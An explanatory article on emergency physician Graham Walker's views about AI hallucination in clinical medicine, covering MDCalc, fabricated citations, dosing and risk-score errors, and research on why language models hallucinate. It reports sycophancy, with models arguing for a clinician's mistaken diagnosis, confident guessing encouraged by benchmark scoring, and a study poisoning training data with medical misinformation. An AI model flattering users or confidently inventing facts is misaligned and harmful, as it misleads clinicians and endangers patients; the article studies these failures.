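# Graham Walker on AI hallucinations in clinical medicine

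## Who Graham Walker is and what Walker has said about clinical AI

Graham Walker is an emergency physician in San Francisco who co-founded MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, and now heads its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has campaigned, written and spoken about how medicine should use AI. Much of his commentary is about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, and their tendency to present invented information as fact, which computer scientists call hallucination. Walker believes hallucination results from how these models work and has become less frequent. His greatest worry about their use in hospitals is that their wrong answers are worded as confidently as their right ones.

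### Career and commercial interests

Walker earned his medical degree at Stanford and trained in emergency medicine at St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center in Manhattan, according to his speaker biography in Fierce Pharma Week's *Graham Walker, MD*. He then spent nearly two decades with The Permanente Medical Group, the physicians' organisation that treats Kaiser Permanente's 4 million members in Northern California. He worked there as an emergency physician and a clinical informaticist, a clinician who helps design and run a health system's software. An earlier biography, in the podcast notes for Muted in Medicine's *AI in Medicine*, gives his title as Co-Director of Advanced Development. In Dirty White Coat's interview *AI vs. Doctors* (2025), Walker said he split his week about evenly between clinical shifts and "AI tech transformation" for a group of some 10,000 physicians. The newer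 Fierce Pharma Week biography describes his work at Permanente in the past tense.

Walker built the first version of MDCalc in 2005, as a trainee who did not see why he should memorise dozens of risk scores. Walker and Habboushe (2025), in *A Letter From the Founders*, call it a coping mechanism rather than a company. Joe Habboushe, whom Walker met during residency, is also an emergency physician and is now MDCalc's chief executive. The site offers nearly 900 calculators, and its founders say it reaches more than four in five US clinicians. Building With AI's *How to Build AI Tools That Doctors Actually Use* gives a figure of over 70% of US physicians, and Heidi's *Mission Before Monetisation* (2026) gives 85% of US clinicians. These figures cover different populations and probably all come from the company, but even the lowest would make MDCalc widely used in American medicine.

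Walker also co-founded Offcall, a company that tries to reduce physician burnout, and hosts its podcast, *How I Doctor*. In Offcall's *How Two ER Doctors Created the Top Clinical Tool for Physicians* (2025), he interviewed Habboushe about MDCalc's growth without outside funding. Abridge, which sells AI software that drafts clinical notes, sponsored the episode.

This gives Walker a commercial interest in the argument over clinical AI. MDCalc competes for physicians' trust with companies that sell AI answers to clinical questions, and it is also building AI products. In January 2025 Walker said MDCalc was developing generative tools internally to help clinicians find the right score or search the medical literature. By that December, Walker and Habboushe were promising AI-powered search that explains its choices, a home screen that adapts to each user's specialty, and other new tools and integrations.

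MDCalc's main asset is a reputation for checked evidence, so it gains when physicians distrust fluent chatbots. It would lose, however, if they concluded that no product built on a language model should be used in patient care. Walker's position, that the technology is flawed but usable under strict conditions, is the one that suits MDCalc best. He may still be right, but his claims should be checked against outside evidence where it exists. Walker and Habboushe do discuss the general problem of commercial bias. The notes to their June 2026 conversation with Heidi, which sells AI documentation software, list "biased money" and the ethics of monetising physicians' attention among the topics.

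### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and generates its answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. For instance, a physician who asks a model for evidence on a drug might receive a citation to a trial that never took place, with plausible authors and journal.

Some physicians prefer the word confabulation to hallucination. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an object, such as a voice in an empty room, whereas a patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with an invented account and doesn't realize it is invented. Speaking to Dirty White Coat, Walker credited the usage to Jonathan Chen, an informaticist at Stanford, and explained that the models "don't know that they're making a mistake". Neither word fits perfectly, since both were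 meant to describe human minds, but confabulation doesn't suggest that the system perceives anything.

Clinical decision support is any tool that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient, such as a pop-up warning about a drug interaction, a calculator or a chatbot. A clinical decision rule is a narrower kind of tool, a fixed set of criteria or points, derived from patient studies, that estimates risk or guides testing or treatment. Under the NEXUS criteria, for example, a patient with a possible neck injury does not need imaging if all five of these conditions hold: no midline neck tenderness, no neurological deficit, normal alertness, no intoxication, and no other injury painful enough to distract from the neck.

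Other rules add up points. The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index uses items such as age, pulse and existing disease to estimate the risk of death for a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. In their letter, the founders describe a critical care physician in Australia who had one intensive care bed and two very sick patients. She calculated the index for one, a man with a pulmonary embolism, and judged him safe to move to a ward. The bed went to the other, a woman with sepsis who was getting worse. The company chose this anecdote, but it illustrates the sort of help MDCalc has traditionally offered.

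A rule of this kind gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, and a physician can look up the study it came from. An LLM may word its answer differently each time, and any given sentence may not be based on a particular study. Walker makes a related distinction between predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an outcome, and generative AI, which produces text or images. He thinks generative AI will not be good at building new risk scores but may help clinicians find existing ones.

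### The Physicians' Charter of 2023

Walker's first substantial public project on AI was a document written with other physicians. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Walker, by his own account, became obsessed with it and showed it to everybody at work. In *Advancing Clinical Workflows With Responsible Healthcare AI* (2024), a podcast interview with the software company Memora Health, he recalled being "both excited and a little scared for the future". He thought the technology might harm patients but might also greatly help his colleagues. He found other physicians through LinkedIn, some of them outside the United States, and "we all just decided to make a collaborative Google Doc". They wanted to state what physicians hoped the future would look like for themselves and their patients, and to protect the bond between the two.

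The result was the Physicians' Charter for Responsible AI, which appeared in August 2023. MDCalc's *Who's Responsible When AI Gets It Wrong?* gives a slightly different account of its origin. It also begins with a LinkedIn post, but adds that Habboushe asked what the future would hold if the technology went wrong. MDCalc's team then opened the question to a broad group of practising physicians. They produced ten rules grounded in the four pillars of medical ethics (usually listed as respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), and contributors from various specialties wrote the chapters.

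Fierce Pharma Week credits Walker with creating the Charter and Muted in Medicine names him as its author, while MDCalc treats it as a company initiative involving many people. These accounts are compatible if Walker led a group effort, which is also how he described it in 2024. A rule in the Charter is therefore not necessarily Walker's personal opinion.

Fierce Pharma Week describes the Charter as a practical guide to "safe, accurate, and fair AI" in healthcare settings. None of these accounts lists the ten rules or quotes the wording on generative AI. A general commitment to accuracy is not a position on hallucination, so the accounts give no basis for attributing one to the 2023 text.

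### Interviews and remarks, 2024 and 2025

The published Memora Health interview covered responsibility and workflow but not hallucination. The earliest detailed statement found from Walker on hallucination dates from January 2025, when he spoke to Mel Herbert, the emergency physician who hosts the podcast Dirty White Coat. Walker was active on LinkedIn well before then, so earlier remarks may well exist. The episode came out on 17 February, but Walker described a paper dated 8 January as about a week old, so the recording was made in mid-January.

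Herbert asked whether the newest models hallucinated less or whether the problem was intrinsic to the technology. Walker answered "Both", which sums up most of his later position.

Most of the conversation was instead about whether AI can do a physician's job. The two discussed a study in *BMJ Open* that compared GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with Swedish doctors on cases from the specialist examination in family medicine. The cases were open-ended, and graders gave points for each relevant matter that an answer covered. With a constipated four-year-old, for example, a candidate might earn one point for asking about diet and another for family history. GPT-4 scored below the average family doctor and far below the best.

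Walker liked the design because it was closer to practice than a multiple-choice test, but he added that somebody still has to get the story from the patient before any model can work on it. He also pointed out that the journal had received the paper in March 2024 and that ChatGPT no longer used the model. The score is therefore of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. His point about getting the patient's story remains more relevant because the tests leave that step out.

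Walker's hopes for AI in that interview were fairly modest. He wanted a scribe that would listen to him tell a patient about possible appendicitis, write the note, and have orders for blood tests, pain relief and a CT scan ready for him to sign when he got back to his desk. He also wanted "a little guardian angel on my shoulder" to ask, before he discharged someone, whether he had considered another diagnosis. He compared ChatGPT to a pretty good intern, who should suggest too much and whom the senior physician then overrules. In each case a physician makes the final decision. Walker also shared Herbert's fear that for-profit owners would use any time saved to cut staff and give the remaining physicians more patients.

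There is less on record from the rest of 2025. In June, Walker and Sarah Gebauer, an anesthesiologist who works on AI governance, gave a webinar for clinicians. The show notes to Offcall's *We're Sharing AI Secrets for Clinicians* list bias and hallucinations as real risks and warn that overreliance can weaken clinical judgment, but they don't specify which speaker made which point. Offcall also pointed its newsletter readers to Walker's LinkedIn essay *If AI Is a Crutch, Will Medicine Forget to Walk?*, about how generative AI may affect physicians' thinking. In their December founders' letter, Walker and Habboushe called AI "powerful, promising, but often untested or opaque".

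### Sycophancy and the 2026 review of the Charter

Three years after the Charter, Walker and Gebauer reviewed it on MDCalc's podcast, *MDAware*. Gebauer, who had known Walker since medical school, was a key contributor to the Charter and had since evaluated AI for the research organisation RAND. MDCalc summarised the episode on 1 July 2026. They concluded that some of the Charter holds up well and that some of it was written without anticipating how fast the technology would move.

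HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, places far fewer limits on records once the holder has removed identifying details. Gebauer argued that HIPAA's definition of de-identified data may no longer be adequate, because AI is very good at working out whose record it is from the details that remain. She also said that a charter would naturally demand both privacy and an accurate, unbiased model, but that the two conflict, because such a model needs data from many kinds of patient and each additional record exposes somebody's privacy a little further.

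Walker raised a concern about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Developers train most language models to be agreeable, partly by tuning them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support them. Walker considers this tolerable in an office tool but much less so in a system helping a clinician or patient with a high-stakes decision.

Suppose a physician describes a patient with chest pain and adds that it is probably acid reflux. A sycophantic model will make the case for reflux and mention the heart only briefly at the end. Every statement in the answer may be true, so sycophancy can be harder to catch than hallucination by checking facts and citations. It would also undermine the guardian angel Walker had asked for eighteen months earlier, which is useful only if it contradicts a physician who is about to send the wrong patient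 home. MDCalc's summary paraphrases Walker's concern in a few sentences and does not report how often clinical tools behave this way.

Walker and Gebauer agreed that the Charter needs a 2026 version. The developments it would have to cover all reduce the physician's chance to catch an error. AI agents now operate in chains, where one system's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can pass through several steps before anybody reads it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build more specialised products, make it harder to establish where the underlying data came from. Tools that patients use directly increasingly leave the physician out. These tools are probably the hardest development for the Charter to address, because its founders set out to protect the relationship between patient and physician.

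### The essays of 2026

In August 2026 MDCalc began a series of essays in which Walker writes about the future of clinical decision support. In *Medicine Was Never Clean* (7 August), he objects to AI tools that conceal the uncertainty physicians are used to seeing. A week later, in *The Trust Layer*, he set out the evidence and accountability that he thinks clinical AI needs before it can spread. Three more essays followed: *The Future of Clinical Decision Support Is Silence* on 19 September, *Leave Some Stones Unturned* on 2 October and *Don't Just Do Something* on 31 October.

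These are five of the fourteen essays that MDCalc lists. Habboushe and various guests wrote the others, and some of the titles are easy to mistake for Walker's. Habboushe wrote *Fluent Isn't Correct*, which comes very close to Walker's argument about confident errors. He also recorded the November podcast episode that MDCalc headlined "Confident Isn't Correct", with Madjid Salimi of AMBOSS, a medical reference company that has partnered with MDCalc on cross-checking clinical AI. Habboushe's agreement with Walker adds little independent support, since they founded the same company and sell the same products.

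## Invented facts, citations and calculations

Most of Walker's examples of AI error come from his January 2025 conversation with Mel Herbert on Dirty White Coat. Walker talked about absurd search answers and fake journal articles, and Herbert added a story about a lethal drug recommendation. MDCalc's later writing focuses more on mistakes in risk scores, which are the company's speciality.

### False and misleading facts

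Walker recalled screenshots in which Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza and told pregnant women to eat no more than two rocks a day. He said Google had trained an early version of its language model, Gemini, on posts from the discussion site Reddit, and that anyone could still find the threads where users had made these suggestions as jokes. He added that Google may have given Reddit extra weight for a good reason, since people go there for product reviews.

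Walker is probably right about the glue but not about the rocks, which seem to have come from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The answers also may not have come from training. Both appeared in the summaries that Google places above its search results, and software of that sort uses retrieval, which means it searches a set of documents and has the model answer from what it finds. The model may have summarised a joke that the search had just found. Either way, a person wrote the false sentence and the system repeated it. The output still counts as a hallucination, but a reader could trace it to a source, which is impossible with an invented trial.

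Walker also described a more worrying version of the same problem, in which researchers at New York University added medical misinformation to the Pile, a huge collection of internet documents that developers have used to train many language models. He said the false documents made up only 0.001% of the total, yet models trained on it gave dangerously incorrect medical information with full confidence. He feared that someone could do on purpose what Reddit's users had done for fun.

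In a story Herbert credited to Mike Weinstock, someone asked a language model for a good muscle relaxant in pregnancy, and it answered rocuronium. In a clinic, "muscle relaxant" usually means a drug for something like back spasm, but in an operating theatre or emergency department it can mean a paralytic, which stops the patient's muscles working so that the team can pass a breathing tube. Rocuronium is a paralytic. Anaesthetists give it to pregnant patients, for example during a caesarean section under general anaesthesia, but a woman who received it for a sore back would suffocate unless someone was there to breathe for her.

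Rocuronium is a muscle relaxant, and doctors do use it in pregnancy, so this answer is not strictly a hallucination. The model answered a question that the person almost certainly was not asking. A fact-checker with a pharmacology textbook might well accept the answer, and a study that counted only false statements would miss it. Yet it is far more dangerous than the advice about glue, because no hospital would follow that advice.

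Herbert told the story to make a different point. His company was building an AI search tool for its medical textbook, and the model kept using outside material even when his team instructed it to use only the book. Sometimes it could not identify the source of an answer. But the rocuronium answer came from another model, and restricting that model to a textbook might not have helped, since emergency medicine textbooks also cover rocuronium.

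UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) provides more recent evidence on medication errors, from a tool that physicians use. It describes a University of Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The researchers' examples of errors included a dangerously high drug dose and misread research. A wrong dose is a more realistic hazard than either of the podcast's stories because it is plainly false but still looks like an ordinary answer.

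General-purpose models also make dosing errors. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reported research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which Doximity's own dose verification tool outperformed these models. Doximity was testing its competitors, and Hughes presented the research as part of the company's effort to stand out as the major AI companies move into healthcare.

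Researchers at NYU Langone Health found the opposite when they put three sets of clinical questions to general models and to specialised ones, including OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the specialised products did worse, although their makers market them as a solution to hallucination in general models. The two results may both be correct, since Doximity looked at doses and the NYU team at a wider range of questions. But a physician cannot assume that a product labelled as medical makes fewer errors.

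Walker had passed on to Herbert a prediction that a model limited to medical knowledge might be cheaper to run and more accurate. The NYU result is some evidence against the prediction about accuracy, though the products tested are not necessarily the medicine-only models Walker had in mind.

### Medications in AI-written notes

AI scribes can also make an error called "medication misattribution", which the notes to Heidi's June 2026 podcast list among the topics Walker and Habboushe discussed in a conversation that drew on the HBO hospital drama *The Pitt*. The notes don't attribute the point to Walker, Habboushe or a host, so it may not be Walker's own. They also don't define the term, which could mean recording the wrong drug name or recording someone else's drug, such as the mother's, as the patient's.

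In the television series, a senior doctor introduces an app that summarises visits, and it enters the wrong medication, one with a similar-sounding name, in a patient's chart. She defends the technology as 98% accurate. If that means 98% of individual statements are correct, a note with fifty statements would contain one error on average. The scene is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often real scribes make this mistake.

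A scribe's error is also harder to check than a chatbot's. Anyone can compare a recommended dose with a reference book, but checking what a patient said she was taking requires the recording or the memory of someone who was in the room. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that hallucinations also blur the lines between what a clinician observed, inferred and verified, and that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. If a patient says she takes "a blood thinner, I think", and the note reads "takes warfarin", the note presents a guess as a fact, even if the drug turns out to be warfarin.

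Nobody has a good measure of the resulting harm. Tom Hartvigsen, a data scientist interviewed in the University of Virginia's *The Rise of AI Scribes in Healthcare Raises New Ethical Questions*, said the risks are hard to measure because most scribe errors won't cause catastrophes. A wrong drug name might sit in a chart for months before another physician relies on it.

### Citations

By January 2025, Walker told Dirty White Coat, he was not seeing AI make up journal articles as much, "even when I'm trying to trick it". He remembered GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini as hallucinating a lot. He gave no figures, and he was talking mainly about hallucinations he could confirm. Fake articles are among the easiest to confirm, because a search of a medical database will fail to find them. A slightly wrong sentence about a real disease is much harder to spot, so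 Walker's impression is only weak evidence that those errors had become rarer too.

He was certainly right that the problem had once been severe. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, asked ChatGPT 20 medical questions drawn from 20 published articles and requested references for each answer. They had planned to judge the relevance of three references per answer, but changed the plan when they found that most did not exist. Of the 59 references they checked, 41 (69%) were fabricated. Most of the fakes combined the names of researchers who had published on the subject with a suitable title and a credible journal format. Readers who knew the field might therefore have found them more convincing than other readers would, because they had seen the names before.

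Gravel and colleagues also invited the original articles' corresponding authors to grade the answers. Seventeen did, giving a median score of 60% and identifying five major and seven minor factual errors. The study tested ChatGPT in its first months, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In February 2025, a month after Walker's remark, Tiller and colleagues ran a larger audit, putting 50 prompts to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The prompts covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers wrote them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) gives a median completeness of 40% for the chatbots' references, many of which were incomplete or fabricated. No chatbot produced a fully accurate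 reference list.

That 40% completeness score is not comparable with the 69% fabrication rate from 2023, because real articles with missing details also lower a completeness score. The audit therefore cannot show whether fake references had become less common, which Walker believed they had. It does show that citations were still unreliable when he spoke, at least when someone was trying to provoke mistakes.

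The researchers also judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. About a fifth of the answers (roughly 49) were highly problematic, and 40 of these came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for lists. Answers to closed questions, which often had a single correct answer, were much better. The researchers warned that their adversarial prompts may have made such answers seem more common than they are in ordinary use (BMJ, *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete*, 2026).

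Both summaries identify the chatbots by product, not by model version. Developers often replace the models behind these products, so the audit was more than a year out of date when it appeared and is now nearly two years out of date. Physicians can't use the audit or the 2023 study to determine how often the models of late 2026 invent references.

The UW School of Pharmacy finding about misread research suggests that wrong descriptions of real papers may now be a more pressing problem than invented citations. A tool that retrieves articles before it answers will usually cite real papers. A physician who clicks on the reference will find a genuine paper and may check no further. To catch the error, she has to read the paper and compare it with the answer, which takes far longer than discovering that a cited paper doesn't exist.

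### Calculations

Walker's view that building risk scores is a job for predictive AI fits how researchers usually build them. They collect data on many patients, record who had the outcome, and use a statistical method such as regression to work out how much each finding should count. They then set the points and test the score on new patients. A chatbot that proposed a plausible list of risk factors and weights would have skipped these steps.

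MDCalc warned in November 2026 that language models can also make serious mistakes when applying an existing score, even though this looks much easier. The model has to recall the right criteria and cut-offs, find the matching details in the patient's record, assign the points and add them up. A mistake at any step makes the total wrong, so the total can be wrong even when the model adds the points correctly.

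Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether language models would do better at medical math with calculators. Their paper, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, describes 48 calculations, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Sites such as MDCalc are built for people, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a free set of tools that AI systems can use. The model reads the clinical text and passes the values to the tool, which applies the formula.

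Accuracy rose from 33% to over 95%, with large gains for both GPT and LLaMa models. The researchers also write that recent models had got calculations of this kind wrong one-third of the time. A model with 33% accuracy is wrong two-thirds of the time, so the two figures probably come from separate tests.

Models in late 2026 are far better at arithmetic than those in this study, so its baseline error rates are a poor guide to current products. The design is still useful because it separates applying the formula from reading the chart. A calculator will not omit a cut-off, but it will give a wrong answer if the model enters the wrong age or overlooks a previous illness.

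### A head injury and a chest pain

Habboushe opens *Fluent Isn't Correct*, his November 2026 essay for MDCalc, with a 65-year-old man who slipped on ice, hit his head and briefly lost consciousness in front of a witness. He is fully alert, with the maximum Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15, has not vomited and has no signs of a skull fracture. A resident reports that the man is negative under the Canadian CT Head Rule and proposes sending him home without a scan.

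She is wrong, because under the rule an age of 65 or more is itself a high-risk criterion. The other high-risk criteria are a coma score below 15 two hours after the injury, a suspected open or depressed skull fracture, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, and two or more episodes of vomiting. The man has none of these, and a year earlier the rule would not have required a scan.

A teaching case by Chamberlain (2019) shows how easy the mistake is to make. A 36-year-old woman slips on ice, hits her head and loses consciousness for a minute. She too has a coma score of 15, no vomiting and no sign of a fracture, and the rule is negative for her. Apart from the ages, the two descriptions are almost the same. A language model trained on many cases like hers might well produce the same reassuring conclusion for him, although Habboushe's anecdote cannot show how often that happens.

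The opposite mistake is to treat everybody over 65 as positive. In a practice question by Guo (2024), in *Friday Board Review*, a 66-year-old driver hits his head on a car window but does not lose consciousness. Readers must say what would justify a scan under the rule, and age is the only criterion he appears to meet. But according to *Applying the Canadian Head CT Criteria to Older Adults* (2026), researchers validated the rule in adults who had lost consciousness, lost their memory of the event or become disoriented. Unless the driver had amnesia or was disoriented, the rule does not strictly apply to him. He may still need a scan, but the physician would have to justify it on other grounds. A model can therefore quote every cut-off correctly and still apply the rule to a patient it does not cover.

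The same paper analysed patients aged 65 or over who came to 11 emergency departments in Canada and the United States after a fall from standing height. It concluded that those with an unclear history of head injury, or of losing consciousness, had a high enough risk of serious bleeding to merit a scan. Software that treats "unknown" as "no" would therefore wrongly class some patients as not needing one. *Applying the Canadian Head CT Criteria to Older Adults* gives a mortality of 15% for bleeding in the skull after such a fall.

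Even so, most patients whom a physician wrongly sends home will come to no harm. Of the patients on whom the rule was based, 8% had an abnormal scan and 1.5% needed an intervention, according to notes on Podchaser for an episode in which Habboushe discusses the rule. A physician could therefore act on a faulty answer many times before a bad outcome revealed the fault.

Habboushe has a commercial reason to stress this kind of error. Earlier in November, MDCalc had launched CrossCover, which removes identifying details from clinicians' questions to AI tools and checks the answers against established medical evidence. Yesil (2026), in *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*, points out that such a check depends on the quality of the databases it uses and does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. The resident's error is still real, and anyone can confirm it by looking up the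 age criterion.

A points score can fail in the same way. The HEART score estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event in a patient with chest pain. It gives zero to two points each for the history, the electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. Consider a hypothetical man of 64, for whom a model recalls the age bands slightly wrongly and awards two points instead of one:

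| Item | Finding | Correct points | Model's points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| History | Moderately suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 64 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk factors | High blood pressure only | 1 | 1 |
| Troponin | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 (low risk) | 4 (moderate risk) |

The model has added correctly and got four of the five items right, but its one error has moved the patient into a group that physicians often keep for observation and further tests. Walker worried about this sort of waste when he imagined an AI tool persuading an inexperienced clinician to put a needle into a sprained ankle. The reverse error would be more dangerous. If the man were 65 and the model gave him one point for age instead of two, his true score of 4 would become a 3, and physicians might send him home.

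## Whether hallucination is intrinsic to language models

Walker answered "Both", meaning that hallucination was intrinsic to language models and also becoming less common. He told Dirty White Coat that it was intrinsic because the tools are "just trying to predict the best next word". He also compared the models to Wikipedia, where anyone could edit the page on appendicitis to put the pain on the left side of the abdomen, but the page is probably right.

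Walker did not take the argument any further. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A language model produces words that are likely to follow the words before them.
2. A likely statement is not necessarily a true one.
3. The model therefore produces true and false statements by the same process.
4. Developers can therefore make false statements rarer but cannot eliminate them.

Only the first step and the conclusion come from Walker, who called the technology improved but "certainly not perfect". The two middle steps are the simplest way to connect that first step to the conclusion.

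"Intrinsic" could mean that the error rate will never reach zero, that errors will never become rare, or that a model can never detect its own errors. Walker's words support only the first claim. His comparison with Wikipedia implies that errors can become rare. He said that the models don't know when they are making a mistake, but he then immediately described how a model can find the mistake when it gets its own answer back.

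### Likely words and true statements

Physicians sometimes hear a cruder version of the first step. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, write that a model generates each word by considering the previous one and not the whole sequence. This is wrong, and a model that worked that way would be much worse than any current product. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of an older kind of model that looked only at the last two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart, and if they are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. A modern model uses the whole prompt, which may include a patient's entire history.

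Kalai and his co-authors, three of the four from OpenAI, trace hallucinations to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text. They argue that errors would arise even if every sentence in that text were true. They don't think that writing one word at a time causes hallucination; people also speak one word at a time.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose somebody has to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can do this job by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, and the two error rates are linked:

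error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − calibration gap

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are real and half are random errors. The ratio is tiny when each question has many wrong answers, as a birthday does with 364 wrong dates. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability a model assigns to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at sorting claims about it. Its misclassification rate is then about one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

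Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Neither result depends on the design of the model or the quality of its data.

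Medicine has facts of both kinds. A student who understands the kidney can work out roughly what kidney failure does to potassium, but nobody can work out that the Canadian CT Head Rule sets its age limit at 65 rather than 62. Thousands of pages repeat that limit, so a model will usually get it right. A drug interaction that appears in a single case report is more like an obscure person's birthday. If the theory is right, models should be least reliable on the rare facts that a physician is most likely to look up.

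*Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026) builds on the earlier theorem's framework and points out that it has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A correct new diagnosis would therefore count as a hallucination, but a mistake copied from a Wikipedia page would not. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but its proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. It expects models to make more errors when trained on real text, which does contain them.

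Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards successful results. These models still produce text piece by piece, but training has taught them more than to predict "the most likely next word".

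The extra training can remove some errors. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, one. This kind of mistake was never intrinsic to language models, although in 2024 it looked like a clear example of Walker's point.

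### Abstention and the grading of models

A model that always answers "I don't know" is a simple counterexample to the fourth step. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful one, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, declines everything else, and never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also disputes the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable.

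Walker can reply that nobody would buy that program. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorists who have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Step four is therefore about right for a model that has to answer whatever a physician asks, but wrong for one that may decline. The practical issue is how many questions such a model would have to decline.

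OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Declining about half the questions cut errors by almost two-thirds, while accuracy fell by only two points. But the newer model still got more than half of its attempted answers wrong (26 out of every 48), so the answers it did give were not trustworthy.

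Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of declining to answer because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) added that the later stages of training destroy a model's calibration by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error.

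"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should say "I don't know", because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.5.

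OpenAI has an interest in a diagnosis that presents the fault as fixable and puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. The arithmetic is still correct and easy to check. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but think this impractical because harm varies with the task and the user. It may be more practical for a clinical product, because its makers know that stating a wrong dose is worse than stating none.

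Penalties would not have prevented the rocuronium answer in Herbert's story. Kalai and colleagues exclude from their analysis errors that depend on information missing from the prompt, such as misunderstanding a question about phones from someone who meant landlines. "Muscle relaxant" is ambiguous in the same way, and the model needed to ask what the drug was for.

### Confabulation and self-checking

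Walker relays Jonathan Chen's term for the error, "confabulation", which implies that the model is unaware of its mistakes. If a model were unaware of them in every respect, it could never check its own work.

"Confabulation" is a good description of a model's first answer, but it doesn't follow that an error in that answer is undetectable. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's answers and internal activity carry information about whether a statement is likely to be correct. Repeating a question can also expose a guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. All three were wrong, and the disagreement alone showed that at least two had to be.

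In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues use the words hallucination and confabulation interchangeably and compare these errors to physicians' cognitive biases. A model may anchor on the beginning of a prompt and neglect later details, or settle on one plausible diagnosis before considering others. Kim and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in the training data, not to anything like human psychology. Asking for alternative diagnoses is a standard remedy for anchoring in physicians, and prompts that do this may also help with models.

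Walker told Herbert that technology companies were already checking answers before users saw them. In his example, the system detects a medical question, identifies the subject, say appendicitis, and drafts an answer. It then writes a test prompt telling the model to act as an emergency physician and assess whether the draft seems accurate. If the draft passes, the system sends it to the user. Walker did not say what happens if it fails. The system could report that it has no reliable answer, or it could try again, but retrying until a draft passes may only produce a more plausible error.

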